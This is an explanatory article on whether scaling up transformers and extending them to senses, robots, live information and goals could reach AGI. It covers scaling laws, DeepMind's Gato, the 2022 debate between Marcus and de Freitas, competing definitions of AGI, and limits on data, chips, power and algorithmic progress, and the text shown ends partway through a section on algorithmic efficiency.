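# The scaling argument for AGI: extending transformers to senses, robots, the internet and goals

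## What is the claim that extended transformers can reach AGI?

The scaling argument is that engineers can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most cognitive work, by building on the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its supporters think no new paradigm is necessary if engineers make transformers larger, train them more efficiently and extend them to images, sound, robot bodies, live information and goals. Critics reply that such a system could not learn some part of human intelligence at any size. The dispute took its present form between May 2020, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3, and May 2022, when DeepMind published a single network that could chat, play video games and move a robot arm.

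### Tokens, parameters and training

A transformer reads and writes tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The network replaces each number with a vector, which is a long list of values, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors for others, in proportions that depend on what those tokens are. The vector for "it", for example, can take in information from the noun a few words back. After the last layer, the network gives each vocabulary entry a probability of being the next token.

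The parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that fix how the vectors mix and change on the way through. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. They start out random, and so do the predictions. In next-token prediction, a training program feeds in existing text, checks what probability the network gave to the token that really came next, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have raised it. For a text of tokens s₁ to s_L, training lowers the loss:

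loss = −[log p(s₁) + log p(s₂ | s₁) + … + log p(s_L | all earlier tokens)]

This measures how badly the network predicted the text as a whole. Pretraining means running this procedure over a very large collection of text, mostly from the internet, before anyone adapts the model to a particular use.

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) argues that learning to predict the next word can teach a machine more than style. It traces how the prediction error, or loss, falls as a model learns, measured in bits per character. A program that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. This falls to about 5 once it has learned how often letters and spaces occur, and to 3 to 4 once it has learned spelling. At around 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense. Further gains are tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, for example, saves less than 0.02 bits per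 character on average. People doing the same task reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern claims that the remaining gap consists of what we would call understanding. A model predicts slightly worse if it expects ice cream to melt in a freezer or loses track of which character in a story has died.

GPT-3 also showed in-context learning. A user could put a few examples of a task into the input, such as unscrambled anagrams or translated sentences, and the model would then do new cases without any change to its parameters. Nobody had designed it to do this, and its predecessor GPT-2, which was 117 times smaller, had shown far less of it.

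Researchers measure the computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Gwern puts GPT-3's training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a day of work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### The premises and who denies them

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model's performance improves predictably as its size, its training data and the computation spent on it grow.
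2. The same network can learn anything that engineers can turn into tokens.
3. Current systems lack senses, bodies, live information and goals, and nothing of another kind.
4. Resources and efficiency will keep growing for long enough.

The claim that models improve predictably rests on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training compute. Doubters mostly question how much a lower error matters. The best known is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University. In his Fortune commentary *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of roughly half a trillion dollars.

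Theorists who prove limits on what a transformer can compute reject the claim about tokens, at least for some classes of problem. People who expect text, electricity or money to run short can accept the rest of the argument and still think that growth will stop before it leads to AGI.

Most of the disagreement is about what is missing. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has argued that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may take more fundamental advances. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report this view in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* but don't share it. Marcus thinks that comprehension itself is missing. If either LeCun or Marcus is right, a bigger network with cameras, motors and a web browser would still lack something essential.

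### From GPT-3 to Gato

The "strong scaling hypothesis", as Gwern described it in 2020, holds that once researchers have an architecture that works fairly uniformly on many kinds of data, they can train ever larger networks and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all of it. Gwern also proposed a mechanism. A large network contains many small sub-models, and those that memorise learn fastest. But a sub-model would have to be enormous to store every sum on the internet, while one that encodes the rule for addition can stay small, so with enough data the network comes to rely on the rule. This was conjecture, and Gwern acknowledged several ways it could fail: training might need more text than exists, models might go on absorbing surface facts without ever reaching abstraction, or abstraction might need a different architecture. Nor could anyone say which abilities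 the next drop in the loss would bring. Gwern's own answer to that question was "I don't know".

Gwern had also already considered extending transformers to senses, bodies and goals, and wondered whether GPT-3 would set off a race towards one a hundred times larger. This larger model would be trained on video, photographs and robotics as well as text, and would form the core of an agent that learns by trial and plans across thousands of tasks. In October 2025, Gwern added the note "Roughly, yes."

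DeepMind, which Gwern had described in 2020 as sceptical of the whole idea, produced the first well-known attempt. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one transformer, Gato, on text, pictures, games and robot data together. The main technical step was to write all of these as one sequence:

- Text: a standard tool splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and gives each piece its number, from 0 to 31,999.
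- Images: the program cuts each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, reads them off row by row, and a small image network turns each square into one vector.
- Button presses: these are whole numbers already, from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint torques and the arm's readings of its own position: the program squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1, sorts it into one of 1,024 equal bins, and adds 32,000 to the bin's number. A torque of zero becomes token 32,512.

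For games and robots, the sequence lists in time order what the agent observed, a separator, what it did, and what it observed next. Gato was trained with the ordinary next-token loss, but only on text and actions, so the network received images and sensor readings without having to predict them. To run it, an operator first gives it a recorded demonstration of the task. Gato then receives an observation and produces action tokens one at a time. Software converts these back into torques or button presses, the robot arm moves or the game advances, and the next observation comes in.

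Gato had 1.18 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. DeepMind kept it small so it could control a real robot arm, which needed a command 20 times a second. Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist programs. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of them. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, while a version trained only on Atari did so on 44. With a real arm, it stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes in 50.2% of attempts, against 49% for an earlier system built only for that task. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong. Across the three model sizes tested, the smallest with 79 million parameters, larger models did better with the same amount of data.

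The format worked, but the evidence was mixed on whether the different kinds of data helped one another. Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of training, then trained smaller versions of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on a limited number of demonstrations of each. On two tasks, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly job, the version with the broadest training learned best. On a navigation task, adding data from other environments didn't improve on data from the same environment, although training on pictures and text alone did help. On the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random parameters seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Unlike GPT-3, Gato also could not learn a new task from its input alone, because its window of 1,024 tokens was too short to hold an informative demonstration. A network that stores hundreds of separate skills satisfies a weak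 reading of the premise about tokens, but AGI would need the strong reading, in which skills combine and carry over to new tasks.

### The exchange of May 2022

A columnist at The Next Web pointed to this gap and compared Gato to a console that holds 600 games. Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who helped build Gato, answered on Twitter: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make the models bigger, safer, more efficient in their use of computation and faster at producing output, and to give them smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of data), innovative data, and the ability to learn from both live and recorded experience. Solving these problems, he said, would deliver AGI. He argued that philosophy about symbols would not help, since large networks can create and manipulate symbols themselves.

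Marcus replied within days in a newsletter post, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022). He named the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he conceded that this was not quite fair, because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus objected that these systems still failed to combine parts into a whole. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could paint an astronaut on a horse but failed at "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Critics of neural networks had described such failures in 1988, and he thought 34 years of growth had not fixed them. He called it "sheer inductive folly" to infer from success on some problems that the same method would solve all of them. He wanted researchers to learn from how people reason about the physical world and acquire language and concepts.

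Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) pointed out that newer versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but denied that this addressed the underlying problem. Single examples cannot settle this central disagreement. Supporters of scaling expect the whole class of errors to shrink as models grow, while Marcus expects new errors of the same class to keep appearing. His prediction is reasonable only if someone specifies the class in advance.

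By then there were three positions. De Freitas held that scale and a known list of extensions would be enough. Marcus held that the field was taking the wrong approach, or at least that the best approach might be a different one. A middle group considered scale necessary but expected to need further discoveries. Gwern had called a version of this view the "weak scaling hypothesis" and attributed it to DeepMind. In this version, researchers must find the right algorithms for each part of a mind, and can then scale up each part. Murray Shanahan, also at DeepMind, sounded closer to this group. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind* (2022) that he wrote, "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," but saw little in Gato to suggest it.

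The line between "scale suffices" and "one more discovery" is less clear than these slogans suggest. De Freitas's own example of research towards smarter memory was S4, a sequence model that is not a transformer because it does not use attention. If any new component counts as an extension, the scaling argument can hardly turn out false, so it makes a substantive claim only if the extensions are specified in advance.

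### What counts as AGI

Whether robots belong on that list depends partly on what AGI means. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001.

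Several current definitions of AGI cover only cognitive work. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework compares systems with skilled people on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a "competent" AGI outperforms half of those people. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that even the framework's 2025 update places current systems one level lower, at "emerging". Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors. They use a different name, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all jobs, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

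Other definitions of AGI require physical action. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running tracker, requires a machine that performs at the level of the median human and can also act on the physical world. Burnell and colleagues take a position in between, listing ten mental faculties and including motor movements in one of them, "generation", alongside speech and text.

The choice of definition changes what the scaling argument has to prove. If AGI requires only cognitive ability, a failure in robotics would not refute the conclusion, and bodies matter only if a system must act in the world to learn to think. If AGI also requires physical ability, the argument fails unless transformers can do a plumber's work. The psychologist Steven Pinker would reject both definitions. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he called the question ill-conceived because he considers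 "general intelligence" a meaningless concept. His objection gained some support on September 6, 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026).

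### A profile of what was missing in 2025

Marcus himself co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which makes it a useful yardstick for both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. They adapted human tests of these abilities for machines and made each ability worth a tenth of the total score. An AGI would score 100%.

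| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | None |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Finding rules from examples; adapting to feedback |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Sounds, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
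| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Made-up facts; some fluency tasks |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | Visual reasoning; scanning; part of perception |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Sight and hearing accounted for 12 of the 30 points between the two models, counting working memory for images and across the senses. That fits the claim that adding modalities moves a system towards AGI, though partly because of how the test is designed, since a model that cannot take in pictures scores nothing on picture tests. GPT-5's zero for memory storage fits the claim less well. It could not keep anything it learned from one session to the next, although smarter memory had been on de Freitas's list three years earlier.

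Khoja and Hiscott sorted the gaps by the kind of work needed to close them. Khoja co-wrote the definition, but the judgement is his and Hiscott's, not the whole group's. They expected ordinary engineering to solve the problems with vision, sound, speed, reasoning and false statements. They thought only continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment, would need a breakthrough, one about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024 but short of a paradigm shift. This puts them, in the division above, among those who think scale is necessary but not enough.

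The score only partly tests the scaling argument. It covers senses but not bodies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that it also leaves out autonomous agency, so a system could reach 100% without pursuing any goal of its own accord. Live information counts for little, because Hendrycks and colleagues treat web search as a "capability contortion", a workaround that hides poor recall and a lack of memory for experience. They treat very long inputs the same way. Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test a system together with its built-in tools. The equal weighting is also a choice, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

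There are no newer scores on the same scale. In August 2026, the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Burnell and colleagues illustrated their protocol with invented systems. There is more recent evidence for single abilities. For on-the-spot reasoning, the ARC-AGI puzzles test whether a solver can work out an unfamiliar rule. In October 2025, Khoja and Hiscott still placed models below people on these puzzles. By September 2026, the leaderboard of the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, showed GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on the first version, 95.0% on the second and 99.95% on the third, which consists of interactive games. Other models released that month scored from 3% to 96% on the games.

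Astra's result on the games depended heavily on its harness, the software that supplies a model's observations, tools and memory. It got its near-perfect score with an OpenAI harness that improved its memory, and scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness, as Forrester reported. The model also lost what it had worked out during a game when the run ended. On this measure, the reasoning gap of 2025 has largely closed, but the gap in lasting memory is still as the profile described it.

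## How much is left to gain from larger networks and more data?

Benchmark profiles can't separate the effect of size from everything else that changed between two models. Researchers who want to study size directly train many small models, record the loss each one reaches and fit a formula that they can extend to larger ones. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

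L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the loss added by limited training. Together, these two terms are the reducible error, the only part of the loss that scaling can remove.

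Training a network takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the network does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct its parameters. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer must therefore trade network size against the amount of text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised using ten times the compute to train a network with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times for the same increase in compute. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained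 on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, later corrected the constants. The researchers read the data off a published chart and found that the original constants fitted it poorly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the results. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind actually used for Chinchilla.

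| | Original constants | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and a | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and b | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Reducible error, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.227 | 0.157 |
| Reducible error, ten times both | 0.113 | 0.069 |

Making both the network and the dataset ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute, from about 5.9 × 10²³ to 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and roughly halves the reducible error with either set of constants. The total loss changes little, falling from 1.97 to 1.89 in the refit, where the floor is 1.82. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, falls from 7.2 to 6.6, with a floor of 6.2.

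Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the refit, a run of that size, with compute split optimally between parameters and tokens, would have a reducible error of 0.084. If the formula holds that far, ten thousand times the compute would cut this to about 0.016, removing about four-fifths of it.

It is hard to know whether this holds that far. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from fitting programs that miss the best fit. But on artificial data, estimates from two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor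 of 75. The shape of the formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) changes how the two penalties combine. In one test far outside the fitted range, its error was 1.57, against 9.82 for the Chinchilla form, though in another test the two were nearly equal. The evidence that loss keeps falling is much stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

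*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company also pays to run its model, which costs less if the model is smaller. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). By the refitted formula, this leaves a reducible error of about 0.113, while a model 3.3 times larger could have reached 0.103 with the same training compute.

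### From lower error to ability

People don't use a model for its loss, and *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this problem as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer points to the smooth fall in loss over millionfold increases in compute, and to OpenAI's report that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with far less compute. The Skeptic answers that models already beat people at predicting the next token, so the curve may have little to do with generality. The Skeptic adds that popular tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, mostly reward remembered facts.

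Even if loss and ability are connected, a steady fall in loss doesn't necessarily produce a steady rise in ability. If a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that errs on 8% of steps finishes the task 2% of the time. If its error rate keeps halving, its success rate goes to 13%, 36%, 61%, 78% and then 88%. The success rate starts near zero, rises quickly, and then levels off, even though the error rate improves steadily. A large gain in one skill also barely changes the average loss, as in Gwern's example of the pronouns.

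Gwern could not say in 2020 which abilities a lower loss would bring, and the problem remains. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models, which are networks that have been pretrained but not trained further. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

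### Parameters, experts and synapses

The N in the formula counts the parameters of a dense network, which uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, which replace one block in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small routing network scores the experts, sends the token's vector to the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs. The computer has to store all the parameters (the total parameters), but only those used for a given token (the active parameters) count towards the 6ND.

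Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus, a mixture-of-experts model, has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so training it takes about a twenty-third of the compute per token that a dense network of the same size would need. An early study found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks when they are very large. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this finding was too pessimistic because the study had kept the number of training tokens fixed.

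Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability even among transformers. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, scores 129 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scores 144 with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active.

Comparisons with the brain need at least as much caution. A person has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is about 570 times the number of parameters in GPT-3. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) count each synapse as a parameter and estimate that a person learns from about 200 million tokens. That is 500,000 parameters per token, whereas Chinchilla had one parameter for every 20 tokens. They conclude that today's networks are far too small for the amount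 of text they learn from.

The comparison shows that one learning system, the human brain, can learn from very little language with a great many connections. It doesn't show how large a transformer has to be, because nobody knows how many parameters are needed to do what a synapse does. The 200 million tokens also leave out everything a child sees and touches. Nor do people start from random parameters, since, as Patel's Believer notes, the genome carries a compressed record of what evolution selected. The Believer also uses biology to argue for scaling. According to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain enlarged to its mass, which suggests that evolution produced human intelligence partly by scaling up a design that already worked. This is encouraging for scaling transformers only if they are also such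 a design, and the neuron count is no evidence that they are.

### The supply of text

Larger networks need more training text, and the supply is finite. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need some 800 trillion.

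Developers can train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023, using models of up to 9 billion parameters, that up to four passes over a text were almost as good as new text. The benefit of further passes shrank and eventually disappeared. If the result holds for models thousands of times larger, four passes over 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

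Repeating training text can cause overfitting, in which the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Larger networks overfit more readily. Vegesna and colleagues reported in November 2026 that two known remedies, applied more strongly as the network grows, keep the loss falling on a fixed body of text where earlier recipes make it rise. The remedies are weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every parameter towards zero during training, and training several networks and combining their predictions. With 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives a network of 250 billion parameters. At 10²⁹ FLOP, the formula from Vegesna and colleagues gives about 7,000 times as many in total across the group of networks. This is a huge extrapolation, as they had checked their rule for settings such as weight decay only up to 16 times the compute used to fit it.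 If it holds even partly, developers can make up for missing text with compute, at a high price.

Synthetic data, text that models write to train other models, is the least certain source. Patel's Skeptic calculates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more text than exists, and thinks the whole project is doomed if synthetic data fails. The Believer replies that a model only needs to be better at judging answers than producing them. It can then write many attempts, keep the good ones and learn from those.

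Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, is a partial success for synthetic text. About 40% of its training mix was synthetic, and it scores 131 on the ECI, slightly above Llama 3.1 405B. But much of that text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model when the work began, so Phi-4 is better evidence that synthetic text can transfer ability to a smaller model than that it can help surpass the best existing models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said in 2025 that data had replaced compute as the main limit on their best models, according to Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models.

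Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right. The Skeptic had also claimed that nobody had raised a model's underlying abilities with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That claim now looks doubtful, at least for mathematics and programming, where large gains have accompanied such training. But the method may mostly bring out abilities the base model already had, as the essay *Slowdown After 2028* suggests.

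### Chips, power and money through 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold each year. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. The increase in compute from GPT-4 to such a run would be proportionally as large as the increase from GPT-2, which wrote only rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

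| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several US sites |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Chips equal to 20 to 400 million of Nvidia's H100 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images, sound and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Current ways of connecting chips |

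Latency is a limit because each batch of text must pass through every layer, and the corrections must come back, before the next batch can start. Beyond a certain point, larger batches stop helping. But power is likely to run short first. Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Better chips, simpler number formats and longer training would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, which is still around 200 times as much as Llama needed.

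Training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If it ran for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, it could do a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, which trained xAI's Grok 4. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

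A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 400 times larger than the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4. To reach that size between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, the largest run would have to grow by a factor of 3.8 each year. That is slower than the recent average but faster than the supply of chips is growing. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, down from about six in 2023. Leading companies can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their combined share can double only about twice.

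Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI thinks runs may stop getting longer after 2027. Larger sites also tend to take longer to build, although this has been less of an obstacle than expected. Epoch AI once projected late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, and now expects it to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic, predicting that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, just as natural text runs out.

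*AI in 2030*, a follow-up study by Epoch AI, still found it likely that growth would continue through the decade. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer, commissioned it. The study lists nervous investors, tight regulation, and shortages of chips and energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break. The physical limits leave room for a training run several hundred times larger than any known one, but perhaps not for a second increase of that size.

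### Have the returns diminished?

Some critics accept that the loss will keep falling but object to the amount of compute this takes. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that on OpenAI's original scaling curve, halving the loss took about a million times as much compute. His figure is for the whole loss, and the hundredfold figure in the worked example is for the reducible part only, so the two are compatible. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was now returning to an "age of research". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

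GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to prove the critics right. OpenAI had trained it across several clusters of machines because no single cluster was big enough. It cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o for input and ten times as much for output, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Many people found it disappointing, and an Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believed OpenAI judged it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. GPT-5, which came later, used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

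| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o, last 2024 version | November 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

GPT-4.5 scored 8 points above GPT-4o on the index and 2 points above the trend line for models without reasoning training, though it was one of the ten models used to draw that line. These scores don't look like a failure of scaling. GPT-4.5 disappointed because o1, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering, had already scored 5 points more. Two months later, GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 at a far lower price. Extra pretraining had become a worse investment for OpenAI than the alternatives. OpenAI was also short of chips. The Epoch AI analyst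 estimated that it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have tied up at least 200,000.

Progress as a whole has not slowed. The highest score on the index rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra's score as 166, which matches the trend fitted to models up to June 2026. But the resources have grown exponentially while the score has risen linearly, so Ord's complaint about cost still applies. Because the index has no natural unit, the linear rise doesn't prove that usefulness grows steadily.

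The index also reflects better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer computation when answering, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it tested, at about the time these other changes arrived. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

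Comparing models within a family comes closer to isolating the effect of size. Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on about the same 15 trillion tokens, and they score 115, 125 and 129. The first increase in size added 10 points and the second added 3.5, which is within the margin of error. Returns to size alone diminished, as the scaling law implies they should, because adding parameters shrinks only one of its two penalties when the amount of training data, D, stays fixed.

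The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 cover only base models, so they exclude the effects of reinforcement learning. On computer code kept out of training, the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, had dropped substantially by GPT-6.2, and was lower still for an unreleased model. Sutskever's remark therefore better fits the period before he made it than the year after. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

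Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide progress in the years when the graph is flat. The later drop is harder to attribute to measurement, but better algorithms and cleaner data also lower the loss, and the graph doesn't separate their effects from the effect of size.

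## How much do better algorithms add?

To separate the effect of better methods from that of size, researchers measure how much less computation a new method needs to match an old result. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, so if that compute falls by two-thirds in a year, efficiency triples. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a network to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The measure also includes gains from cleaner or better-chosen training text, so the word "algorithmic" is used loosely.

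Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If methods are three times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and should perform like a run of that size using last year's methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives the example of OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU. This implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Customers see the trend in prices, as when GPT-4.1 matched the far more expensive GPT-4.5, though prices also depend on chips and profit margins.

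### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard figure. The researchers collected over 200 results on two text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law that lets efficiency grow over time. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3. The 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. With updated data, it widened to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that without this assumption the growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

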